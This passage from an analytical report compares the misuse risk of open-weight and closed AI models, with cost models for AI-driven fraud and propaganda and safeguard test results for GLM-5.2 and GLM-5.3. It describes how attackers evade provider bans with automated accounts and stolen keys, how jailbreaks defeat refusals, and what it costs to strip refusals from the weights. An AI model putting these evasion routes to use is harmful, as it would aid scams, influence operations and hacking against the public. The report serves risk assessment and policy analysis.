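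- A third-party host charges Z.ai's own launch price for GLM-5.2, which The Executive Brief's *GLM-5.2 crushes GPT-5.5 on long-horizon coding, costs 1/6th on API* gives as $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens.
- The closed interface sells GPT-5.5 at six times that price, which is the ratio Z.ai advertises.
- Eight suitable chips cost $3 each per hour to rent. Together they write 2,000 tokens per second, after ten hours of setting up.

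The rental price and speed are guesses, and real ones vary a good deal.

| Route | Calculation | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closed interface, GPT-5.5 | 6 × $1,580 | $9,480 |
| Third-party host, GLM-5.2 | 500 × $1.40 + 200 × $4.40 | $1,580 |
| Rented chips, GLM-5.2 | 37.8 hours × 8 × $3 | $907 |

The closed interface costs about ten times as much as the rented chips, but most of that gap comes from comparing two different models. For GLM-5.2 alone, renting chips saves only $673. If Z.ai had kept the model closed and charged the same price, self-hosting would have saved no more than that. Z.ai might have charged more, though, without competition from other companies hosting the model.

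The saving also depends on keeping the chips busy. At 500 tokens per second instead of 2,000, renting would cost about $2,900, nearly twice what the host charges. The two cost the same at roughly 1,000 tokens per second.

An attacker may not need such a large model. An 8-billion-parameter model fits on one chip, and even at the same 2,000 tokens per second it would write the million messages for about $83. Companies with closed models also sell access to small ones cheaply, so the low cost isn't a clear advantage for open weights.

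All these sums are small compared with the cost of human labour. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, used reports about Russian propaganda offices to estimate that paying a person to write a short social media post costs about $0.44. A million such posts would cost about $440,000, though they would be shorter than the messages in the example. Under his assumptions about wages and reading speed, paying people to check a million AI-written posts would cost about $90,000. An operation that checks its output therefore saves far more by replacing human writers with any model than by choosing the cheapest way to run one.

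Price matters more to an automated fraud with very few victims. If each victim loses $1,000, the fraudster needs ten victims per million messages to cover the cost of the text on the closed interface, two with the host and one when self-hosting on rented chips. Self-hosting could therefore make a scheme with very few victims worthwhile, but a scheme with 100 victims per million messages would earn far more than the text costs on all three routes. These figures exclude the cost of delivering the messages.

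The assumed machine could write about 864,000 messages a day, so the attacker would need twelve of them, and a company willing to rent them out, to write ten million a day. The Chinese dating-app company that Anthropic caught had sent about 170,000 messages a day through Claude, which is about a fifth of what one machine could write. A closed provider's limits hadn't prevented that volume.

### Prices for long hacking runs

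Hacking can use far more text per attempt than fraud does, because an AI agent keeps rereading files and the results of its commands. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the cost, at the developers' advertised prices, of a 100-million-token attempt to break through a simulated network. The second column of prices covers tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

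| Model | 100-million-token run | Average cost per task, and the model it was paired with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | $15.17 (GLM-5.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | about $46 | $6.12 (Opus 4.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | $12.50 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 (Opus 4.5) |

With $10,000, an attacker could buy about 118 runs with either Claude model, 217 with GLM-5.2 or 8,400 with V4-Pro. Cheap runs are valuable if repeated attempts eventually succeed, but thousands of attempts may all fail at the same step. V4-Pro made less progress through one simulated corporate network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was itself not a leading model for hacking.

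These are prices for hosted access to different models, so they don't show how much self-hosting saves. They reflect each model's size, the profit each company wants, and any discounts. GLM-5.2's $46 is $0.46 per million tokens, about a third of its list price for input, probably because hosts charge less when an agent resends the same text. AISI also ran the open models through other hosts, so its actual bills may have differed.

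The figures do cast doubt on the ratio of six in the message example. GLM-5.2 cost slightly more than half as much per run as the Claude models, and Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* also puts its running cost at roughly half that of leading American models. If the closed interface charged only twice as much as the host, sending the million messages through it would cost $3,160 instead of $9,480.

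### How attackers get round the limits

An attacker can often avoid a closed provider's limits by using more accounts. If a provider let each new account spend $100 in its first month, the $9,480 job would need 95 accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that attackers now register accounts automatically, exploit free trials and switch between accounts to get past usage limits. Other attackers use stolen access keys, so somebody else pays for their use of the closed model. The ShinyHunters attackers broke into a French retail chain while using one such key.

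Musser assumed that getting around each ban takes a worker half an hour to two hours, which costs about $6.84 on average. If a provider caught the sender once in every 1,000 messages, bans would add about $6,840 to the cost of the million messages, compared with $684 if it caught the sender once in every 10,000.

A propagandist who can choose between a closed model and an open one should prefer the closed one only if

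$$P\lambda < c\,\frac{p_1-p_2}{p_2}$$

Here $P$ is the cost of getting round a ban, $\lambda$ is the chance that a single output leads to a ban, and $c$ is the cost of producing and checking an output. $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of the closed and open models' outputs that are usable. When the two are the same model, $p_1$ equals $p_2$ and the right-hand side is zero. Any chance of a ban then makes the open copy cheaper, provided that running costs are equal and the setup cost is negligible.

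The formula also shows how much one open model can weaken the limits on closed ones. Musser estimated that, with no open alternative, very good detection could raise the cost of a campaign of ten million posts by as much as about $3.5 million. If an open model 90% as good were available, the increase would be less than $250,000, because the propagandist would switch to it. Once such a model is public, publishing another of similar quality would add little risk of this kind.

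His figures use 2023 prices and mostly Russian wages. Automatic registration has probably made bans cheaper to get around since then, which would reduce the added risk of open weights by making closed access less restrictive. Self-hosting still spares attackers some trouble. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security company Halcyon, told Axios that criminals who used to buy stolen keys, jailbreaks or specially made malicious models can now use GLM-5.2 to build their own tools for phishing and fraud.

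### Documented campaigns

Most documented cases of AI-assisted fraud and propaganda involve closed models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describe several, and the first also has evidence on one operation that ran open models. The best-documented case involving open models is a Russian network of fake news sites, described in Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025).

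| Campaign | Model | Known results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cambodian romance scam aimed at Indonesian men | ChatGPT and OpenAI's API | Scammers' own records suggest hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day |
| Posts for the Russian network Rybar | ChatGPT | Between 57 and over 150,000 views for tweets from one batch |
| Chinese posts against American data centres | ChatGPT | Little or no response |
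| CopyCop | Very probably self-hosted versions of Meta's Llama 3 without refusals | Over 300 websites in 2025, and often a wide response on social media |
| Chinese police campaigns against dissidents and foreign politicians | Some use of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on local machines | One unit counted over 50,000 posts, of which fewer than 150 got more than 300 shares or comments |

Other reports from 2025 describe more cases of misuse of closed models. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers fraud networks that probably operated from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that used Claude to run more than a hundred fake social media accounts for paying clients. In August 2025, Anthropic also reported that North Koreans had used Claude to commit employment fraud.

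The number of known cases involving open and closed models is poor evidence of which models criminals prefer. OpenAI has reported disrupting over 40 networks since February 2024, but it can search only its own records, and nobody has comparable records for private copies. Investigators learned about the open-model cases largely because the operators were careless. The Chinese operator used ChatGPT to edit reports. CopyCop's articles contained leftover remarks from the model, and John Mark Dougan, the American who very probably runs the sites, showed some of his software in an interview with French media. OpenAI also found in 2025 that some groups use several models, so a case that appears to one company to involve only a closed model may also involve an open one.

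CopyCop seems to have chosen a private model to avoid what Dougan saw as Western models' bias against Russia, rather than to produce more text. He wanted to train a model on Russian state media. The private model also made mistakes, and one supposed exclusive ended with a note about how the model had rewritten it. Recorded Future suggests that removing the refusals may have made the model worse at following instructions, though its small size could also explain the mistakes.

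### Whether text is the bottleneck

Generating more text adds little risk if a campaign already has more than it can get people to read. The Rybar tweets are a good test of this because ChatGPT wrote them from a single prompt. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed from one with 827. A larger batch from a privately run model wouldn't have given the smaller account more readers.

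Evidence from the Russian network CopyCop also suggests that publishing more material does not by itself bring a larger audience. Of the 35 American sites that Recorded Future found in April 2025, 29 had only republished rewritten news. The network's successful stories spread through sympathetic influencers. Portal Kombat, another Russian network, probably produces more material, yet CopyCop's stories consistently spread to several social media platforms. Google Threat Intelligence Group also found that AI had not given influence operations any breakthrough ability.

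Social media companies, email providers and phone networks are therefore probably a more important check on this kind of misuse than an AI provider's rate limits. They can remove accounts and block messages whichever model wrote them. The Chinese operator reported that within days, platforms had removed almost 200 of the accounts used against Japan's prime minister. Musser notes that maintaining a large set of fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts, but also that investigators often catch coordinated accounts because they repeat the same text. A model can make such accounts harder to catch by wording every post differently.

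A lack of skill may also limit high-volume use. Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security told Axios that criminals want to use AI to work on a massive scale but mostly don't yet know how. If he is right, removing a provider's limits will help a few capable groups now and more people later, as ready-made tools spread.

The argument that text is plentiful applies less well to fraud. A romance scammer has to keep up a personal conversation with each victim, often in a foreign language, so writing and translation are much of the work. The Cambodian network used a chatbot to greet its targets, and then its staff took over with help from ChatGPT. This network and the dating-app company reached a large scale on closed models, so rate limits and account checks did little to protect their victims. Private copies would have helped them more by letting them avoid the bans than by allowing extra volume.

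## Separating openness from the capability lag

Most documented misuse involves closed models, partly because providers can search only their own records. The best closed models have also been more capable than any model people could download, which gave attackers a reason to choose them. This capability lag, the time by which the best open models trail the best closed ones, distorts any comparison of the harm from today's open and closed models.

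### Ability and openness in one table

If open models have caused little harm so far, openness may be fairly harmless, or the models may have been too weak to help attackers much. Similarly, a leading closed model could cause serious harm because its safeguards are poor or just because it is very capable.

The table below extends the earlier worked example, with the same invented figures for access and monitoring. Attackers who use the weaker model are one fifth as likely to succeed as those who use the stronger one.

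| Expected harm | Closed access | Open weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker model | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Stronger model | 0.50 | 1.55 |

Only a comparison within a row gives the added risk, which is 0.21 for the weaker model and 1.05 for the stronger one. Comparisons of today's models usually set a weaker open model against a stronger closed one. Here the open model causes 0.19 less harm, because its openness adds 0.21 but its weakness subtracts 0.40. Publishing weights roughly triples the harm in both rows, but someone who saw only those two cells might conclude that it reduces harm.

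That conclusion could also go out of date quickly. Once attackers using the open model are about a third as likely to succeed as those using the closed one, the open model causes more harm, even though the effect of openness hasn't changed.

The same problem affects evidence against closed models. The espionage group GTG-1002 may have chosen Claude because no downloadable model in 2025 was as good at the work. If so, its campaign shows how useful a strong model is to spies, but not that closed access is as dangerous as publication.

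Researchers could get closer to a fair comparison by matching an open model with an older closed one of similar ability, such as GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.5. The two would still differ in price, customers and how carefully their developers protect them. A better comparison would use a single model offered both with open weights and through closed access. GLM-5.3 was closed for 11 days before it was opened, but attacks can take longer than that to be discovered.

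### How far behind open models are

AISI's July 2026 estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag in hacking comes from two kinds of test. The first was 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and web security, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

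The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out just under seven months earlier.

In AISI's unpublished tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months, so the lag in hacking seems to have shortened. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

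The research organisation Epoch AI measures general ability with an index that combines many benchmarks. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) takes the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and finds the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six months if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed one. For example, Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). By the stricter rule, it was therefore at least five months behind.

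Several other estimates are similar. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, estimated that open models lag closed ones by 5.7 months in hacking. Lyptus also found that the length of hacking tasks AI could manage had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, which implies that open models could manage tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

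| Estimate | Published | What it covers | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability, 2023 to 2025 | 3 |
| AISI | December 2025 | General ability, from outside data | 4 to 8 |
| Lyptus, in The Decoder | April 2026 | Hacking, 291 tasks | 5.7 |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
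| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | about 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

The estimates don't show a clear trend. AISI found the lag in hacking shrinking, but Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four, and its later estimate for hacking is at the top of AISI's range. Differences in the tests and in the definition of catching up could explain all of this variation.

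The lag also depends on the task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a comparison in which the Israeli firm A Security planted flaws in web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. But Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 could complete only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks. Leading closed models completed 9 of 10 and 12 of 12 in separate tests. Open models may have caught up at finding some kinds of flaw while remaining far behind at multi-stage attacks.

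Memorised code can inflate a model's score for finding software flaws. In Irregular's tests on open-source software, code that GLM-5.3 reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the firm examined. A Security built the applications in its test specifically for that test, so memorised answers can't explain DeepSeek's result there.

### A lag looks backwards

Most of these estimates measure how long ago closed models were as good as today's open ones. Defenders need to know how long open models will take to match today's closed ones, and the two can be quite different.

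yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index of general ability, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4 months don't indicate how long open models would need to gain those nine points. They took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, although Epoch AI's average lag for 2023 to 2025 was only three months. AISI warns that its own result can't predict when open models will repeat the recent jumps in hacking ability by Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

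Unreleased models make forecasting harder. Edwards and Emberson note that their method understates the gap when closed developers have better models they haven't released. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos says that Chinese developers may also have very good private models. The same article cites David Sacks's estimate that the United States leads China by six to nine months. That estimate compares countries, so it is a poor substitute for the lag between open and closed models, even though most leading open models are Chinese.

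Tests of the lag usually try to measure what each model can do without safeguards. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, compared the open Kimi K3 with leading American models after switching off the closed models' system-level safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none. This is the right design for measuring ability, but it can't measure the added risk of open weights because it removes the protections that closed access would provide.

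### What defenders can do with the time

As long as the strongest models are closed, their providers can give defenders access before attackers can run an equivalent model unobserved. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026.

A social media post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises a study of 13 large American firms that received Mythos Preview. They disclosed about 120% more software flaws relative to 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model, and about 40% more relative to 26 large firms outside China. The smaller figure is probably more reliable because those 26 firms are more like the 13, though Anthropic's choice of the 13 may have affected both figures. The study counted only the flaws that firms disclosed, not the fixes that users installed.

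Getting fixes to users can take up much of the available time. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. Once attackers have a model this capable, publishing a fix can show them what to attack.

A shorter lag leaves defenders less time, but the formula for added risk doesn't include the lag itself. If two models are equally capable and face equally good defences, publishing either one adds the same risk, even if one trails the best closed model by two months and the other by ten.

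Publishing weights adds more risk when the lag is short, because developers are publishing more capable models and defenders have had less time to prepare for them. In the worked example, publishing the model adds 1.05 units of expected harm before defenders have prepared and 0.525 units afterwards, assuming preparation halves every attacker's chance of success.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic sells one model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which allows a comparison at equal capability. Fable 5's filters cover hacking, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos 5 lacks the hacking safeguards. Anthropic also planned to give some biologists a version without the biology and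 chemistry safeguards but with the hacking ones.

Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 is useful for studying what filters do, because any difference between them on the same tasks must come from the safeguards. In Anthropic's hacking tests, the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress, though nobody in those tests tried to evade the filters.

But nobody outside Anthropic has the weights of Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic can monitor and ban users of both, and it switched both off in June 2026. If Anthropic sold everyone access to Mythos 5, the result would resemble the case in the worked example where users escape refusals and filters but the provider still monitors them. Expected harm was 0.50 under ordinary closed access, 0.965 in that case, and 1.55 with open weights. Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5 could help estimate the first increase, of 0.465, but not the second, of 0.585.

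The two models also have very different users. A year without misuse by vetted security partners would be weak evidence of what the public would do with the same model.

### How long closed access would have held

The added risk of publishing a model's weights also depends on how long closed access would keep an equally dangerous model out of attackers' hands. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of causing 1 unit of harm in each of the next 12 months, and that under closed access the provider would stop the harm after two months. Expected harm is 2.4 units with open weights and 0.4 units with closed access, so publishing adds 2 units.

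Now suppose another company will publish an equally dangerous model after four months, whatever the first developer does. Keeping the first model closed prevents harm only in the third and fourth months. From the fifth month on, attackers use the other model, so publishing the first one adds only 0.4.

| When an equally dangerous open model arrives | Harm if the first model is closed | Added risk of publishing it |
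| --- | --- | --- |
| Not within the year | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| After 8 months | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| After 4 months | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| After 2 months | 2.4 | 0 |

If $r$ is the expected harm per month, $C$ the month in which closed access ends the misuse, $S$ the month in which the substitute arrives and $T$ the end of the period, then

$$\text{added risk} = r\,\big(\min(S,T) - C\big)$$

as long as the substitute arrives after $C$. The formula assumes that having two such models does no more harm than having one. It also shows that a short lag can reduce the added risk of publishing a leading closed model, because the substitute arrives sooner.

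SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports that Anthropic expected many other companies to develop models comparable to Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Speaking about the ability to turn flaws into working exploits, Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep told SC Media in July 2026, "Nothing open-weight is close to that." Z.ai published GLM-5.3 the following month. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On this one measure, keeping Mythos Preview closed delayed comparable open-weight capability by less than five months.

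Other measures would give a longer lag. GLM-5.3's poor results on Irregular's multi-stage attacks suggest that it can't replace the best closed models for everything. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives GLM-5.3 a score of 54.4% at building exploits, compared with 78.0% for Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. In September 2026, publishing the weights of Mythos Preview would therefore probably have added much less risk than publishing those of Mythos 5.

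By November the gap had narrowed on at least one test. The evaluation company Vals had models try to break into two simulated corporate networks, and Mediafax reports that OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder network, the OpenAI model scored 27 out of 31 and the DeepSeek model scored 21.

### Theft and copying

Closed access can also end if someone steals the weights. The chance of this is unknown, but suppose, for illustration, that thieves have a 5% chance each month of stealing the weights in the example and would publish them immediately. If no other substitute appears, the added risk falls from 2.0 to about 1.45.

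A spy agency that stole the weights would more likely keep them for itself. If that agency would cause a quarter of the harm, the added risk falls only to about 1.86, because everyone else still lacks the model. Possible theft is therefore a weak reason to publish unless the thief is likely to share the weights or is the attacker who would do the most harm.

People can also reproduce some of a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic blocks suspected attempts to distill Fable 5 because the copied abilities could spread without appropriate safeguards. The Alibaba case suggests that distillation can happen on a large scale. A copy may still fall well short of the original, since its makers have only the answers they collected. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 trailed the American models by so much.

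Copying differs from a rival's independent release because it requires access to the closed model. If another company distils the model and publishes the result, the harm from that copy belongs in $H_{closed}$, since selling access helped to cause it. Counting the harm there reduces the added risk of publishing the weights, but the harm is also a reason to offer the closed model to fewer people.

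### When every publisher can point to the next one

Each developer in turn could argue that publishing its model adds little risk because someone else will soon publish one just as dangerous, which makes the argument weak.

Suppose developers A, B and C have equally dangerous models ready at the start of the year, after four months and after eight months, respectively. As before, closed access would stop the misuse of A's model after two months. B and C could use the same fix from the day they launch.

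| Who publishes the weights | Months of possible harm | Expected harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 2 | 0.4 |
| C | 6 | 1.2 |
| B and C | 10 | 2.0 |
| A, B and C | 12 | 2.4 |

If all three publish, A can truthfully say that holding back alone would have prevented only 0.4 units of harm, and B and C can say that holding back would have prevented none because A's weights were already public. These amounts total 0.4, but the three releases together added 2.0 units of harm.

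Each developer's arithmetic is correct if its decision doesn't affect the other developers' decisions. But a government setting rules for all three should use the 2.0 figure. Bengio and colleagues' warning that small increments can compound applies here, and judging each release separately would miss most of the harm.

The argument also requires that B would release its model even if A did not. If B publishes because A did, or builds its model from A's weights, then A is partly responsible for the release it uses as an excuse. Developers who want to publish also have an incentive to predict early releases by rivals and to overestimate how dangerous those models will be. Dennison's remark, made shortly before GLM-5.3 appeared, shows how hard these forecasts are even for someone who tests the models.

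A developer doesn't need the forecast if it waits until an equally dangerous open model is available. In the example, if A waits for B, publishing A's weights after four months adds no risk. If all three developers follow this rule, none of them publishes first, and expected harm stays at 0.4. The public loses the benefits of open weights in the meantime, and if one developer ignores the rule, the others are free to publish too.

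## Tests that compare open and closed models under misuse

The worked example uses invented figures for how many attackers get usable help and how many of them the provider then stops. An experiment could measure both. In 2026, researchers tested several open and closed models for misuse, but they mostly compared different models from different companies.

### What an ideal test would look like

The ideal test would randomly assign people to two groups using the same model. One group would have ordinary customer access, with refusals, filters, identity checks, monitoring and bans all working. The other would get the weights, enough rented computing power to run them, and whatever altered copies people would normally share. Both groups would have the same time, money and other tools. Researchers would then count how many people in each group completed a harmful task.

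The tasks would have to be safe substitutes, such as breaking into a simulated network or carrying out a laboratory procedure on a harmless microbe. The provider's staff would have to be unaware of which accounts belonged to the experiment, because otherwise they might watch those accounts more closely than usual.

Two more groups would show where the added risk comes from. One would use the interface with refusals and filters switched off but monitoring still on, and the other would use private copies under a rule that they may not remove the refusals. With all four groups, researchers could measure the effect of losing refusals, the effect of losing monitoring, and the extra harm when both are lost, which was about a third of the added risk in the worked example. They could measure the marginal risk by adding a group with no model.

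The tasks would also have to be much easier than real attacks. With about 200 people in each group, an experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%. In the worked example, 1 novice in 100,000 succeeds under closed access and 60 in 100,000 with open weights. To have the same chance of detecting that difference, an experiment would need roughly 14,000 novices in each group.

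Even this test couldn't measure how many people would attempt misuse, how much harm each success would do, or what would happen as copies circulated for years. But a developer could run it before deciding whether to publish the weights. Participants could use a private copy on secured machines, where the developer couldn't see their requests and participants couldn't remove the weights.

Nobody appears to have published a test that compares misuse of the same model under open and closed access. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss altered the model before its release, but did not include a comparison group that used the same model with working safeguards.

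### Why two tests of GLM-5.2 seem to disagree

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, finished testing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the team downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers without adding filters. In the safeguard tests, the American closed models had the same protections as their public versions.

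| Subject | What CAISI asked for | What GLM-5.2 did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Openly malicious hacking | 30 single requests, each with a stated harmful or unauthorised purpose | Refused most, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks |
| Building exploits | 10 long tasks of up to 300 turns each | Refused none |
| Sensitive biology | A private set of questions | Answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than other Chinese ones |

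GLM-5.2's refusals seem to have depended more on the stated purpose of a request than on how much the answer could help an attacker. The exploit tasks are probably the better guide to misuse, because few real attackers have any reason to state their intent. The biology result is harder to interpret because CAISI graded the answers for compliance and detail but not for correctness.

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's interface and found no refusals. The Next Web reports that the model attempted every offensive hacking task and every "dual-use" biology task (one with both harmless and harmful applications). Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

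The two results probably differ because the testers asked for different things. Any filters Z.ai had would have run on its interface and not on CAISI's servers, so if the access route explained the difference, SaferAI should have met more refusals than CAISI. On exploit building, which probably resembles SaferAI's hacking tasks more closely than the openly malicious requests do, CAISI found no refusals either. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's interface could give different results from its own, so only sending the same questions by both routes would settle whether the route matters.

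SaferAI's result is weak evidence about openness, because it tested both models through an interface. It could have found the same safety gap even if Z.ai had never published the weights, though The Next Web presents it as a gap between open and closed models. The result does suggest that publishing the weights removed little protection that refusals would have provided on tasks like these, since Z.ai's hosted model was already answering. Publication may still have reduced monitoring, but a count of refusals doesn't measure how closely Z.ai watches its customers.

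CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound because it tested using only prompts, while anyone running GLM-5.2 privately can remove its refusals. But CAISI also tested the closed models using only public jailbreaks, and experts have found much better ones. Both sets of results may understate what a determined attacker could get, so the measured gap between them could be larger or smaller than the real one.

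One strength of CAISI's approach is that it can match models by ability. It assumes that model $i$ succeeds at task $j$ with probability

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability and $\delta_j$ the task's difficulty, and it estimates both from the scores of many models on many tasks. By this measure, as in AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 is about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which CAISI also tested with its safeguards on. Comparing these two largely removes the effect of the capability lag, but not the difference between Z.ai's work on safeguards and Anthropic's.

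CAISI also tested whether outsiders could hijack GLM-5.2 while it worked for someone, for example by planting instructions in an email it had to read. None of 31 public attacks succeeded. Publishing a model's weights mainly threatens the safeguards that protect other people from the user. It poses little threat to protections against hijacking, because the person running the model wants to keep them.

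### GLM-5.3 with and without its refusals

In its test of GLM-5.3, published on 29 September 2026, Anthropic also removed the open model's refusals, which CAISI and SaferAI had not done in their tests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and it is considering a stock market listing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

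*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concludes that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits without human help, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a second test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 gained full control of a program's execution in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%.

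The older GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded at none of those 100 tasks. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, writes that Anthropic takes this to mean GLM-5.3 has crossed a threshold. GLM-5.3's four successes against GLM-5.2's none are weak evidence, because if the two models were equally good, all four successes would still go to GLM-5.3 about 6% of the time.

Scores that give partial credit for incomplete exploits are better evidence of a jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. On the benchmark that Anthropic used for its 410 attempts, CAISI measured 21.4% for GLM-5.2 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Z.ai reports 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Different teams ran these tests, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but they also place GLM-5.3 close to Mythos Preview and far ahead of its predecessor.

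GLM-5.3 looks weaker beside Anthropic's newer Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own, unverified results from a timed test of attack development:

| Time allowed | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two hours | 105 tasks | 181 tasks |
| Six hours | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

The four extra hours helped Mythos 5 much more, so a short test could understate its lead. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with the older Mythos Preview, which made the open model seem closer to the best closed models than it was.

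CAISI's 17 September assessment of GLM-5.3 is more independent. CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues note, and placed it about four months behind the American frontier. That gap is at the short end of the range AISI found for earlier open models. This fits Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview.

Anthropic's researchers also had some success working with the model on real software. Vonk describes a day-long session in which GLM-5.3 found several unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a working attack, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. Kumari reports that the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws in eight hours, for $20.40 and 20 minutes of human attention. The supervisors were experts who knew what to ask and how to check the answer, so these sessions can't show how much the models would help a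 novice.

In Anthropic's simulated attacks, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reports that the model took part in harmful work 64% of the time with one technique and 92% with another, and that a copy with its refusals removed did so every time. ITmedia warns that these are separate conditions, so the 100% figure doesn't mean that attackers defeat the original model's safeguards every time. Anthropic reports that the attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

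Fasano and colleagues describe GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards", which seems too strong. Tom's Hardware reports that the official version refuses about as often as Anthropic's models, so its refusals may still stop people who ask plainly and give up when refused. The description is fairer for people willing to make a small effort to get around them.

Removing the refusals took about 2,200 hours of chip time and cost about $4,400, according to ITmedia. The altered model refused about 3%, 2% and 12% of the requests in three standard sets. Tom's Hardware gives a refusal rate of 6%, which is roughly the average of the three. Vonk puts the cost lower, at about $1,200. Both prices are far above the cost of altering a small model in ten minutes, but a professional team could easily afford either, and only one team has to pay because it can share the altered model with others.

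The altered GLM-5.3 did as well as the original on science tests and lost only a few percent on some hacking tests. Earlier evidence that size doesn't protect a model's refusals came from models with up to 70 billion parameters, and this result extends it to a model with 753 billion.

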